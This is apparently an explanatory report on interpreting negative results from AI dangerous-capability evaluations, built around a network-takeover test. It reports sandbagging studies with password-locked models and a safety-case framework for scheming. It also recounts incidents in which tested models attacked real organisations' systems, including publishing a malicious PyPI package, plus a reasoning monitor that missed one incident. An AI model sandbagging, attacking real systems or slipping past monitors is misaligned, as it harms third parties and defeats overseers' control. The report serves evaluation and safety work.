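Evaluators can reduce doubt about the method by trying it on positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. If the method misses the capability in a control, a negative result on another model means little until they find out why. If it detects the capability, they know at least that the task is solvable and that the scoring and tools work.

One control is a small sample, though, and the rule of three also applies to controls. If evaluators try the procedure on ten different control models and it finds the capability in all ten, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing a similar model is still 26%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 control models without a miss, and nobody has 59 different models known to be able to take over a hardened network. Repeated runs of one control can't replace tests on different models. GPT-6.2 Astra's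 12 successes on AISI's Zero Energy show that the setup reliably suits GPT-6.2 Astra, but they count as only one observation of whether it suits other models. Most of the confidence that a method will work on a new model therefore has to come from reading transcripts and understanding why runs fail.

A very strong control can also hide the fact that a test is too short. A single run would almost certainly have detected GPT-6.2 Astra's ability, but it would miss a model at the danger threshold 95% of the time. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes this problem in an analysis of physiological recordings, which found no effect in individual people even though its positive controls had worked. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. They warn that such a finding can be "a negative result about nothing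 at all". In the network example, the best control would be a model that succeeds about 5% of the time. Testing the 59-run procedure on it ten times would cost up to $99,000 at $168 per run.

Controls are least reliable for sandbagging, because an ordinary control model does its best. Researchers can build a better control by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. Taylor, Black and colleagues did this with password-locked models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, all tested on the same evaluations. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one evaluation. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, changing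 the prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Reading transcripts failed partly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified only two of the five correctly.

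Training on a single correct answer to an evaluation question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models had been sandbagging. But evaluators don't need to know that to test whether a capability is present. If a model still fails after such training, sandbagging becomes a less likely explanation.

That result is hard to apply to a network takeover for several reasons. The demonstration had to come from the evaluation task itself, since training on other tasks did not remove the sandbagging. For a 32-step attack, the equivalent would be a complete record of a successful run. In the experiment, a stronger model supplied the correct answers, but the developer of the world's most capable model may have no stronger model to use. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may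 be easier to unlock than models that sandbag of their own accord, and that ten models and one blue team are too few for reliable detection rates. A method that unlocks every password-locked control has passed a necessary check but may still fail on a model that actively resists.

### Using methods that fail for different reasons

Evaluators can lower the floor on the likelihood ratio by dividing the runs among several methods. Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of being unable to elicit the capability, for unrelated reasons, and a dangerous model succeeds on 5% of runs when a method works. The chance that neither method works is 4%. Splitting the 59 runs between them gives a ratio of 0.14, compared with 0.24 if all 59 use one method. With 59 runs of each method, the ratio falls to 0.06, compared with 0.20 for 118 runs of one method.

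The benefit depends on the methods having different weaknesses. Two entirely different scaffolds may both fail if the model is sandbagging. If half of each method's 20% comes from a cause that defeats both, 59 runs of each lower the ratio only to 0.12, and no number of runs brings it below 0.1. A second scaffold helps if the first has bad software, and a wider choice of tools helps if the model lacked one it needed. Further training on the task is the better choice against sandbagging.

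It also helps to check that a change of method made the test more sensitive. In the study of physiological recordings, removing interference made a known effect easier to detect but did not enlarge the effect the researchers were looking for. Evaluators can run a similar check by measuring partial progress. If a new scaffold raises the average number of completed steps from 12 to 25 and no run takes over the network, the failures are better evidence than the same number of failures with no sign that the scaffold helped.

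### Correcting for correlated runs

A method that never works is the extreme case of correlation, but runs are more often only partly correlated. For example, evaluators might make 60 runs on six network layouts, ten per layout, and some layouts may be easier for the model than others. The average success rate can still be 5%, but successes will cluster on the easier layouts, and the evaluators are more likely to see no successes at all than if every layout were equally hard.

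Evaluators can apply the same rough correction, known as the design effect, as for prompts that share a template. With ten runs per layout (m = 10) and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, they divide by 1.9, so the 60 runs carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. Kaur warns against feeding the reduced number into an exact confidence bound. A beta-binomial model is more accurate. It gives each layout its own success rate, drawn from a spread around the average p. The chance that all m runs on one layout fail is the product of m fractions:

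b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Here a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. If p is 5% and ρ is 0.1, then a is 0.45 and b is 8.55, and the probability that all ten runs on one layout fail is 70%. The probability that all 60 runs on six layouts fail is 0.70^6, or 12%. It would be 4.6% if the runs were independent, and about 20% if calculated using the design effect. To bring the 12% below 5%, the evaluators need nine layouts of ten runs each, 90 runs in total.

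New layouts help much more than new runs on an old one. If all 60 runs used the same layout, a model with an average success rate of 5% across layouts would fail them all 39% of the time. With 600 runs on that layout, it would still fail them all 14% of the time. This matters for ranges such as Zero Energy, where a second layout might take months to build. Evaluators with only one layout can still bound the model's success rate on it, but they have little basis for a claim about other networks.

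Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation between runs from a test with no successes, since 60 failures look the same whether or not the runs are related. They have to estimate it from a positive control, partial progress or easier tasks, or assume a high value to be safe. For tests with some successes, AISI has released HiBayES, a statistical framework for results grouped in this way.

### Wording a negative result

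A careful report gives the number of runs, the method, the limits on each run, and the upper bound with its confidence level. It should also specify whether the bound is one-sided. For 59 failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.95%, while the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 6.1%.

| Evidence | Justified wording | Unjustified wording |
|---|---|---|
| 59 failures with one method, no positive control | "The model did not take over the range in 59 runs with this method. If the runs were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate under these conditions is 4.95%." | "The model cannot take over company networks." |
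| 59 failures, and the procedure found the capability in all ten control models | The same wording, followed by "The procedure found the capability in all ten control models, which we expected to do their best." | "There is a 95% chance that the model is safe." |
| 20 failures out of 59 planned runs | "The test is inconclusive. A success rate of up to 14% is compatible with the results." | "Testing found no evidence of the capability." |
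| An uplift study with no significant difference | "The study could not exclude a gain of more than 30 percentage points." | "The model gives no meaningful help." |

"Testing found no evidence of the capability" may be literally true after 20 failed attempts, but most readers will take it as reassurance. Medical researchers have the same problem when a complication does not occur in a study. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* gives an upper bound on the rate of each such complication and adds that these bounds "do not establish that the true event rate equals zero".

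Showing that a model cannot do a task requires much stronger evidence than repeated failures on the task itself. *Safety Cases* accepts that a developer can argue convincingly that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but only with a large margin of safety, because better scaffolding may appear after release. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has such a margin, but a model that completes 25 of the 32 steps in a takeover does not.

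Irregular wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "the capabilities we observed did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The broader claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets, which drops the words "we observed", would have been wrong, because the model later took over the well-secured Zero Energy network. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the targets were different and AISI's setup error gave the model a head start.

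Developers' cautious statements can also be too vague. OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" about Astra and the Critical level, but on its own the phrase would apply to almost any model. It becomes informative when the developer also says which results raised the concern and what further result would settle it.

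## Turning the result into a decision about the model

A developer must decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions, even when testing has not settled whether it is dangerous. If a test can only end in "pass" or "fail", someone has to count every unfinished or undersized test as one or the other, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to count it as a pass. Evaluators avoid this by reporting results as positive, negative or inconclusive. After a positive result, the developer applies the safeguards it planned for that capability. After a negative result, it can treat the model as acceptable until the result expires. For an inconclusive result, it needs a default rule, chosen before the test, for how to treat the model in the meantime.

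### Three possible defaults

The most cautious default is to treat the model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. This makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a needless restriction, and it gives the developer a reason to test properly. In the network example, a developer that stopped after 20 of 59 planned runs must pay for the other 39, about $6,600 at $168 per run, before the restrictions can be lifted. Under the opposite default, the developer could stop early, save that money and still release the model without restrictions.

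The burden of caution falls mostly on legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow or stop honest work, including defensive cybersecurity and some work with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic described its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 as "stricter than would be ideal" and acknowledged that harmless requests sometimes triggered them. Because no test can prove that a capability is absent, these restrictions could last indefinitely unless the developer specifies what evidence would justify lifting them.

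A developer can instead treat the model as acceptable until a success appears. This is reasonable when the developer already has good reason to think the model harmless. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes clearing a new model because it performs worse across the board than one developers already consider safe without safeguards. Running a full series of takeover tests on every small model would waste money. This default also carries less risk when the model runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer can add restrictions if a success turns up later. It suits the most capable models poorly because no stronger model has already passed.

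The remaining option is to keep testing, which works best when more runs are cheap and could change the decision. The Forum describes a sequence in which developers compare the model with earlier ones, then test for skills that experts consider bottlenecks, and finally simulate large parts of an attack. But a rule that calls for more testing is incomplete until the developer also decides who may use the model during the tests and when the tests must end.

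### Comparing the costs

The earlier calculation compared only release and delay. Adding a third choice, release with safeguards, shows when each is the best default. Suppose again that a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and that the evaluators start from even odds. Suppose also that safeguards prevent 95% of the harm from a dangerous model, and that using them on an acceptable model is a tenth as bad as delaying it. The table gives the expected loss from each choice in the network example, counting a needless delay as 1.

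| Failed runs, no successes | Probability of danger | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 28 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 59 | 6% | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 0.1% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 1.0 |

After 20 failures, delay is the best choice, and the developer can use the time to finish the test. After 59, the best choice is to release the model with safeguards. After 100, even release without safeguards is better than delay, but release with safeguards remains the best choice until about 150 failures. Beyond that, release without safeguards is best.

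The answer depends on how effective and how disruptive the safeguards are. If they prevented 99% of the harm, releasing the model with them would have the lowest expected loss even after 20 failures. If they were half as disruptive as a delay, the developer could drop them after 114 failures. But if there is a 5% chance that the elicitation method cannot work on this model, no number of failures would justify dropping them in either case, because the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.05.

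### How developers have handled unsettled results

Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, each with its own package of safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the policy required the stronger package, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that reached the threshold and for any model not yet shown to be far enough below it.

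According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, which are programs that monitor prompts and answers, to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also wanted practice with these safeguards before they became essential. It continued testing and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

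A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users face the same safeguards in both cases, but in the second the safeguards are provisional. Anthropic could lift them after a convincing negative result without retracting a finding that the model was dangerous.

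OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. It applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability, which means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, and the test results were mixed:

- On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the experts' consensus answers.
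- On ten very hard biology questions, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.
- Outside experts thought it could speed up trained researchers considerably, but that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Testing also went wrong on two sets of questions, where the agent's behaviour apparently changed and it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, but those failures are weak evidence of what it could do when working normally.

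OpenAI's main argument for caution was that small improvements add up. Its previous models were already close to the High level, and a developer that compares each new model only with the last could cross a threshold without seeing a large jump. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that the company could not be sure of the danger but releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI then gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in almost the same words.

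### The wording of the 2026 reports

Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said this judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required such an assessment only for models above the threshold. OpenAI extended its High safeguards to three models at once, for both cybersecurity and biology (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

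In August, OpenAI announced the Astra finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

| Model and capability | Developer's wording | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" | Anthropic published a sabotage report |
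| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity and biology | "we are treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | OpenAI applied the High safeguards |
| Astra, cybersecurity | "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | OpenAI restricted internal use and continued testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, new weapons | "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty" | Anthropic kept the existing biological safeguards |

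The phrase "treating as" states a decision without specifying the evidence for it, so a useful report also needs a description of the evidence, such as "cannot rule out." Readers can then see whether the restrictions are based on a verified success or were applied by default.

The Astra case also shows how an inconclusive result can be resolved. In the following weeks, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later, with stronger protections. OpenAI had already strengthened the safeguards that a positive result would require while the model's status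 was still temporary.

When models solve nearly every task, evaluators have few failures left to cite as reassurance. According to rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic can still look at the pace of its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe the speed had doubled. According to the rud.is commentary, Anthropic's policy also sets no formal threshold for offensive hacking, so a positive result in the network example would not trigger any particular safeguard under it.

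In 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Without a definition of "consistently", a reader can't tell how many successes would have changed the conclusion.

### What frameworks and laws require

Anthropic no longer uses the rule it applied to Opus 4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the fixed levels with published risk reports and arguments about overall risk.

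Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the old default did. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it has such a strong argument.

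Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards it introduced provisionally for Opus 4 have therefore become permanent policy, and its later judgement of Mythos 5.1 suggests that newer models need them.

Other companies' policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Without a measurable threshold, nobody can tell whether a test was large enough to produce a negative result. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less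 in practice.

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code, published in July 2025, calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and reduces the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by sandbagging. It also calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later gains in capability. Developers choose the number of runs and the statistical standard themselves.

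California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law holds developers to whatever they have written. If a framework has no default decision for inconclusive results, a developer that releases a model after completing only half of a test may not have violated the framework.

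### A negative result as one premise of a safety case

A developer can argue that a model needs no special safeguards because it is unable to cause the harm. The failed runs support only one premise of such an inability argument. In the network example, the argument needs all of these to be true:

- The model's success rate on the range is below 5%.
- The evaluators drew out its ability at least as well as attackers could.
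- The model did not sandbag.
- Real targets are at least as hard to attack as the range.
- No new method or cheaper computation will change this before the next test.

If each premise independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. Doing enough extra runs to raise the first premise to 99.9% would raise the combined chance only to 81%. If any premise is false, the conclusion changes from negative to inconclusive, but that does not mean the model is dangerous.

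Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show where inability fits into a broader argument. They consider scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and break the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes that outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can use capability tests to argue that the model cannot scheme, or that it could not do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. The developer can also rely on control measures, which are safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to get around them. Suppose the three factors are 20%, 10% and 10%, which multiply to a risk of 0.2%. If a successful attack on a test range raised the last factor to 100%, the risk would be 2%, and the developer would need control measures strong enough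 to bring it back down.

The factors in the formula are not fully separate, because a model that can scheme can also sandbag on the test of whether it could do harm. Evidence about the last factor therefore depends partly on the first. In one of the paper's scenarios, evaluators rate a highly capable hacking model as a medium risk because it underperformed. Balesni and colleagues say that nobody has yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind these arguments, and that numerical estimates would probably be badly calibrated.

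Once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, the case that it is safe has to rest on its safeguards, which need their own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added classifiers and monitoring. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, a gap in a classifier went undetected for 11 months, and Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating after finding it.

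### Do company reports support their claims?

Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), argues that developers publish strong test results and then declare the model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat expert scores on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the model was approaching saturation on the fourth, yet it concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of the High level. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4, but a model weaker than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous. None of the three leading companies said clearly what results would have changed its conclusion.

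Stein-Perlman also doubts the elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had earlier got 0.51 with the previous model. Google DeepMind's score on its AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

One commenter argues that high thresholds may be reasonable because ordinary tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can match experts on a test and still be much less useful in a real project. This is a fair point about multiple-choice questions, and ChatGPT agent's serious mistakes when used by experts support it. But it is also a reason to run a more realistic test, and it does not establish what score would be too high. Anthropic had also cautioned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

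OpenAI later delayed parts of Astra's development and release after its tests, which counts against Stein-Perlman's doubt that test results affected companies' decisions much. The complaint about explanations has held up better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent company reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommended greater transparency where reporting was still limited.

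Outside review can help when a developer cannot publish everything. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published two reviews, one of the report as received and one anticipating changes to the public version, so readers can see how the changes affected its opinion. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information that matters to the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also require the company to arrange a review, which may be private.

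### When a negative result expires

Even if a model's weights stay the same after a test, attackers get better tools, cheaper tokens and new methods. A negative result therefore needs an expiry date as well as a safety margin between the highest success rate the test has not ruled out and the danger threshold.

In the network example, suppose that better methods double every model's success rate every six months. This is an illustration, not a measured trend. A developer that rules out rates of 5% today has no margin, because the same model could reach almost 10% by the next test. To stay below 5% for six months, it must rule out 2.5% now, which takes 119 failures instead of 59. More generally:

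time until expiry = doubling time × log₂(danger threshold ÷ upper bound)

A test with 299 failures and no successes rules out a success rate of 1%. A fivefold rise from that rate takes log₂(5), or 2.3, doublings, so the result would last about 14 months. This estimate depends on the assumed doubling time, and progress is not always smooth. New scaffolding gave GPT-4 Turbo a 14-fold jump, and a margin large enough to absorb a jump of that size would require about 850 failures, which would cost $143,000 at $168 per run.

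Anthropic's early experience shows how hard it is to set margins and dates. Its first policy called for tests every three months and a buffer for models trained with six times as much effective computation. In 2024, the company acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. The company extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict future capability with its methods.

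Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules cover new models well, but an old model could become more dangerous the week after a report if someone publishes a better scaffold.

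Developers can specify events that make a negative result expire early, such as further training of the model, a leak of its weights, or a new method that greatly improves another model's score on similar tasks. If a new method appears, they can rerun a small batch of tests with it and treat the earlier result as inconclusive until those tests are finished.

A conclusion based on a comparison with another model can also become outdated. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. If Anthropic later finds that Fable 5 is riskier than it thought, it will have to reassess Opus 5 as well.

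Retesting protects people only while the developer can still act on the result. If the weights are public, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability a year after release can warn people but cannot withdraw the model, so the safety margin at release has to cover the whole period in which anyone might use the model.

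## Writing the stopping plan and checking that it was followed

Outsiders can check a negative result only if the evaluators wrote down their stopping rules before the first run. A complete stopping plan for the network example fits on one page.

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claims | Possibility: the model can take over this range at least once, starting from one employee's account. Rate: it succeeds in at least 5% of runs. |
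| Thresholds | p0 is 5%, and 0.5% is acceptable. A missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the starting odds are even. |
| Trial | One run on a fresh copy of the network, with new passwords and nothing carried over. |
| Budget per run | Up to 100 hours and $1,000. If the model stops early, ask it to continue, up to five times. |
| Number of runs | 100 complete runs. |
| Improving the method | Practise on older ranges, in up to four batches of 40 runs. Freeze the method when no easily fixed failure remains and a batch shows at most two one-off kinds of failure. If four batches are not enough, a negative result is no longer available. |
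| Positive control | Before run 1 and after run 100, test a model known to take over the range. If it fails, find out why before going on. |
| Checking a success | Pause, read the transcript and inspect the captured machine. Reject a success only on specific evidence that an outside reviewer accepts, then fix the fault and repeat the run. |
| Looks | Check for successes and hazards after every run. Claim a negative result only after run 100. |
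| Positive verdict | One verified success, at any point. Tell the developer at once. If further runs are safe, continue to the fifth success or run 100 to estimate the rate. |
| Negative verdict | 100 complete runs, no verified success and a working control. |
| Inconclusive verdict | Any other ending. The developer treats the model as dangerous until testing resumes. |

The plan requires 100 runs to meet the 1% standard derived earlier. The evaluators test the control twice because the range can break partway through the runs. If a server stops responding at run 40, every later run will fail no matter how capable the model is, and a control that succeeded before run 1 will not reveal the fault.

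The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistering more than a plan. Its definition of preregistration includes reviewing and approving draft reports of the results before evaluators start setting up the model for testing. In the network example, the evaluators could write all three verdicts in advance, leaving gaps for the numbers. They would then find it harder to soften an "inconclusive" verdict under pressure from a launch date.

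They should also deposit the plan somewhere that records the date. If part of it must stay secret, they can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code, which will not match the published one if someone has edited the plan.

### Three ways the test could end

Suppose the scorer records a success on run 8. The evaluators start no new runs until they have checked it. If the success is real, the test result is positive regardless of later runs, but the evaluators do not report a success rate of 1/8. Further runs are safe, so they continue, and the fifth success comes on run 96. The estimated rate is 4/95, or 4.2%, with one-sided 95% bounds of about 2.1% and 9.4%. The true rate could be above or below 5%, but the results are about 1,500 times as probable at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. The developer applies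 the safeguards it planned for a dangerous model.

If 92 failures follow the success on run 8 instead, that success still proves that the model has the capability, but the probability that its success rate is dangerous falls from 50% to 9%. This is still above the 1% standard, so the evaluators report that the model has the capability and that they have not determined whether its rate is dangerous.

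If all 100 runs fail and the control still works, the result is negative, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.95% on the success rate. If success rates double every six months, as in the earlier illustration, the result expires after about four and a half months.

If the developer withdraws access after 30 runs, all of them failures, the upper bound is 9.5%, almost twice the danger threshold, and the probability of danger has fallen only to 20%. The bound is valid even if the developer chose when to stop after watching the results, because every run failed and stopping sooner would only have made the bound higher. But a model at the danger threshold would fail 30 runs in a row 21% of the time, so the evaluators cannot call the result negative.

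The developer still has to decide what to do with the model. Under the losses assumed earlier, the expected loss after 30 failures is 0.80 for delay and 1.08 for release with safeguards. Eight more failures would make release with safeguards the better choice, so a developer that minimizes expected loss has a reason to restore access. The evaluators can resume at run 31 if the model has not changed, but they have to restart the count if the developer supplies a newer version. Both sides can reduce the risk of an interruption by agreeing beforehand on access for all 100 runs and on the evaluators' right to publish how many they completed.

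### Crashes and cut-off runs

Evaluators can replace a crashed run without distorting the result if the crash was unrelated to how well the model was doing. They often can't be sure of that, because long runs have more time to crash and may also be the runs in which the model gets furthest.

Suppose 100 complete runs fail and one other run crashes. In the worst case, the crashed run would have succeeded, which raises the upper bound from 2.95% to 4.6%, still below the danger threshold. Two such crashes raise it to 6.0%, above the threshold. The plan could therefore allow a negative result with one unexplained crash but not with two. If evaluators find from the logs that the model had made no progress before a crash, they can leave that run out of the worst-case calculation.

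A run that reaches its time limit looks much like a crash. A run that uses its full 100 hours is complete and counts as a failure, whereas one that the software cuts off after 30 hours is a crash. The Network advises evaluators to document each problem they find, decide whether to repeat the affected runs and record any fix. Evaluators should use the fault logs to decide whether to repeat a run, before anyone looks at the score.

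### When the test causes harm

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models under test broke into real organisations' systems. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The runs ended in very different ways, and none of those endings fits neatly under success or failure:

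- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another package.
- An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.
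- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. The company shared its name with the fictional target.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), two of these models turned to real systems after having trouble reaching their simulated targets. Their failure to complete the exercise is therefore weak evidence about their skill. Evaluators should classify such a run as halted for a hazard and count it neither as a success on the task nor as one of the 100 failures.

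Someone also has to notice the hazard in time. The earliest of the four incidents dated from January, but Anthropic did not know about the open connection until July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company has since added to its internal tests. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape the test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

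Written instructions are a weaker protection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state what is in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". But in replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, and only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so an instruction at the start might have had little effect by the end. Before testing, evaluators need to close the internet connection and check that it is closed. The Opus 4.6 case is also a reason to give the model a working command for stopping and reporting a problem.

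Repairing the setup may not be enough. In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

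A monitor that halts runs can hide a dangerous capability, because the boldest runs may be the most likely both to trigger it and to succeed. Suppose it halts half of the runs in which a dangerous model would have succeeded, and no others. If the evaluators replace the halted runs, a model at the danger threshold has a 7% chance of getting through 100 complete runs without a success, compared with 0.6% without the monitor. The worst-case rule for crashes also applies to halted runs, so two or more that might have succeeded would rule out a negative result.

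After a hazard, the evaluators pause, repair the setup and test the control again. If the repair could change the model's chance of success, they restart the count from zero. If they cannot make the test safe, they end it. The result is then inconclusive unless they have verified a success.

### What existing standards ask for

Several published standards call for parts of this plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers planning most fully. Evaluators set their goals, resources and analysis, submit the plan to a repository that records the date, and explain every departure from it in the final report. The protocol covers AI evaluations of all kinds, and none of its listed phases mentions a stopping rule. A team could register 100 runs, stop after 30 that all failed, cite lack of time, and still have followed the protocol. Readers would still need a rule for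 deciding whether 30 failures count as a negative result.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Reports should state which results would rule a capability in or out, how many runs were done, what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. For full credit, they must also give resource ceilings, such as the maximum number of tokens. A ceiling does not show how much the model used, and the checklist has no item for when testing was supposed to end or which runs the evaluators left out.

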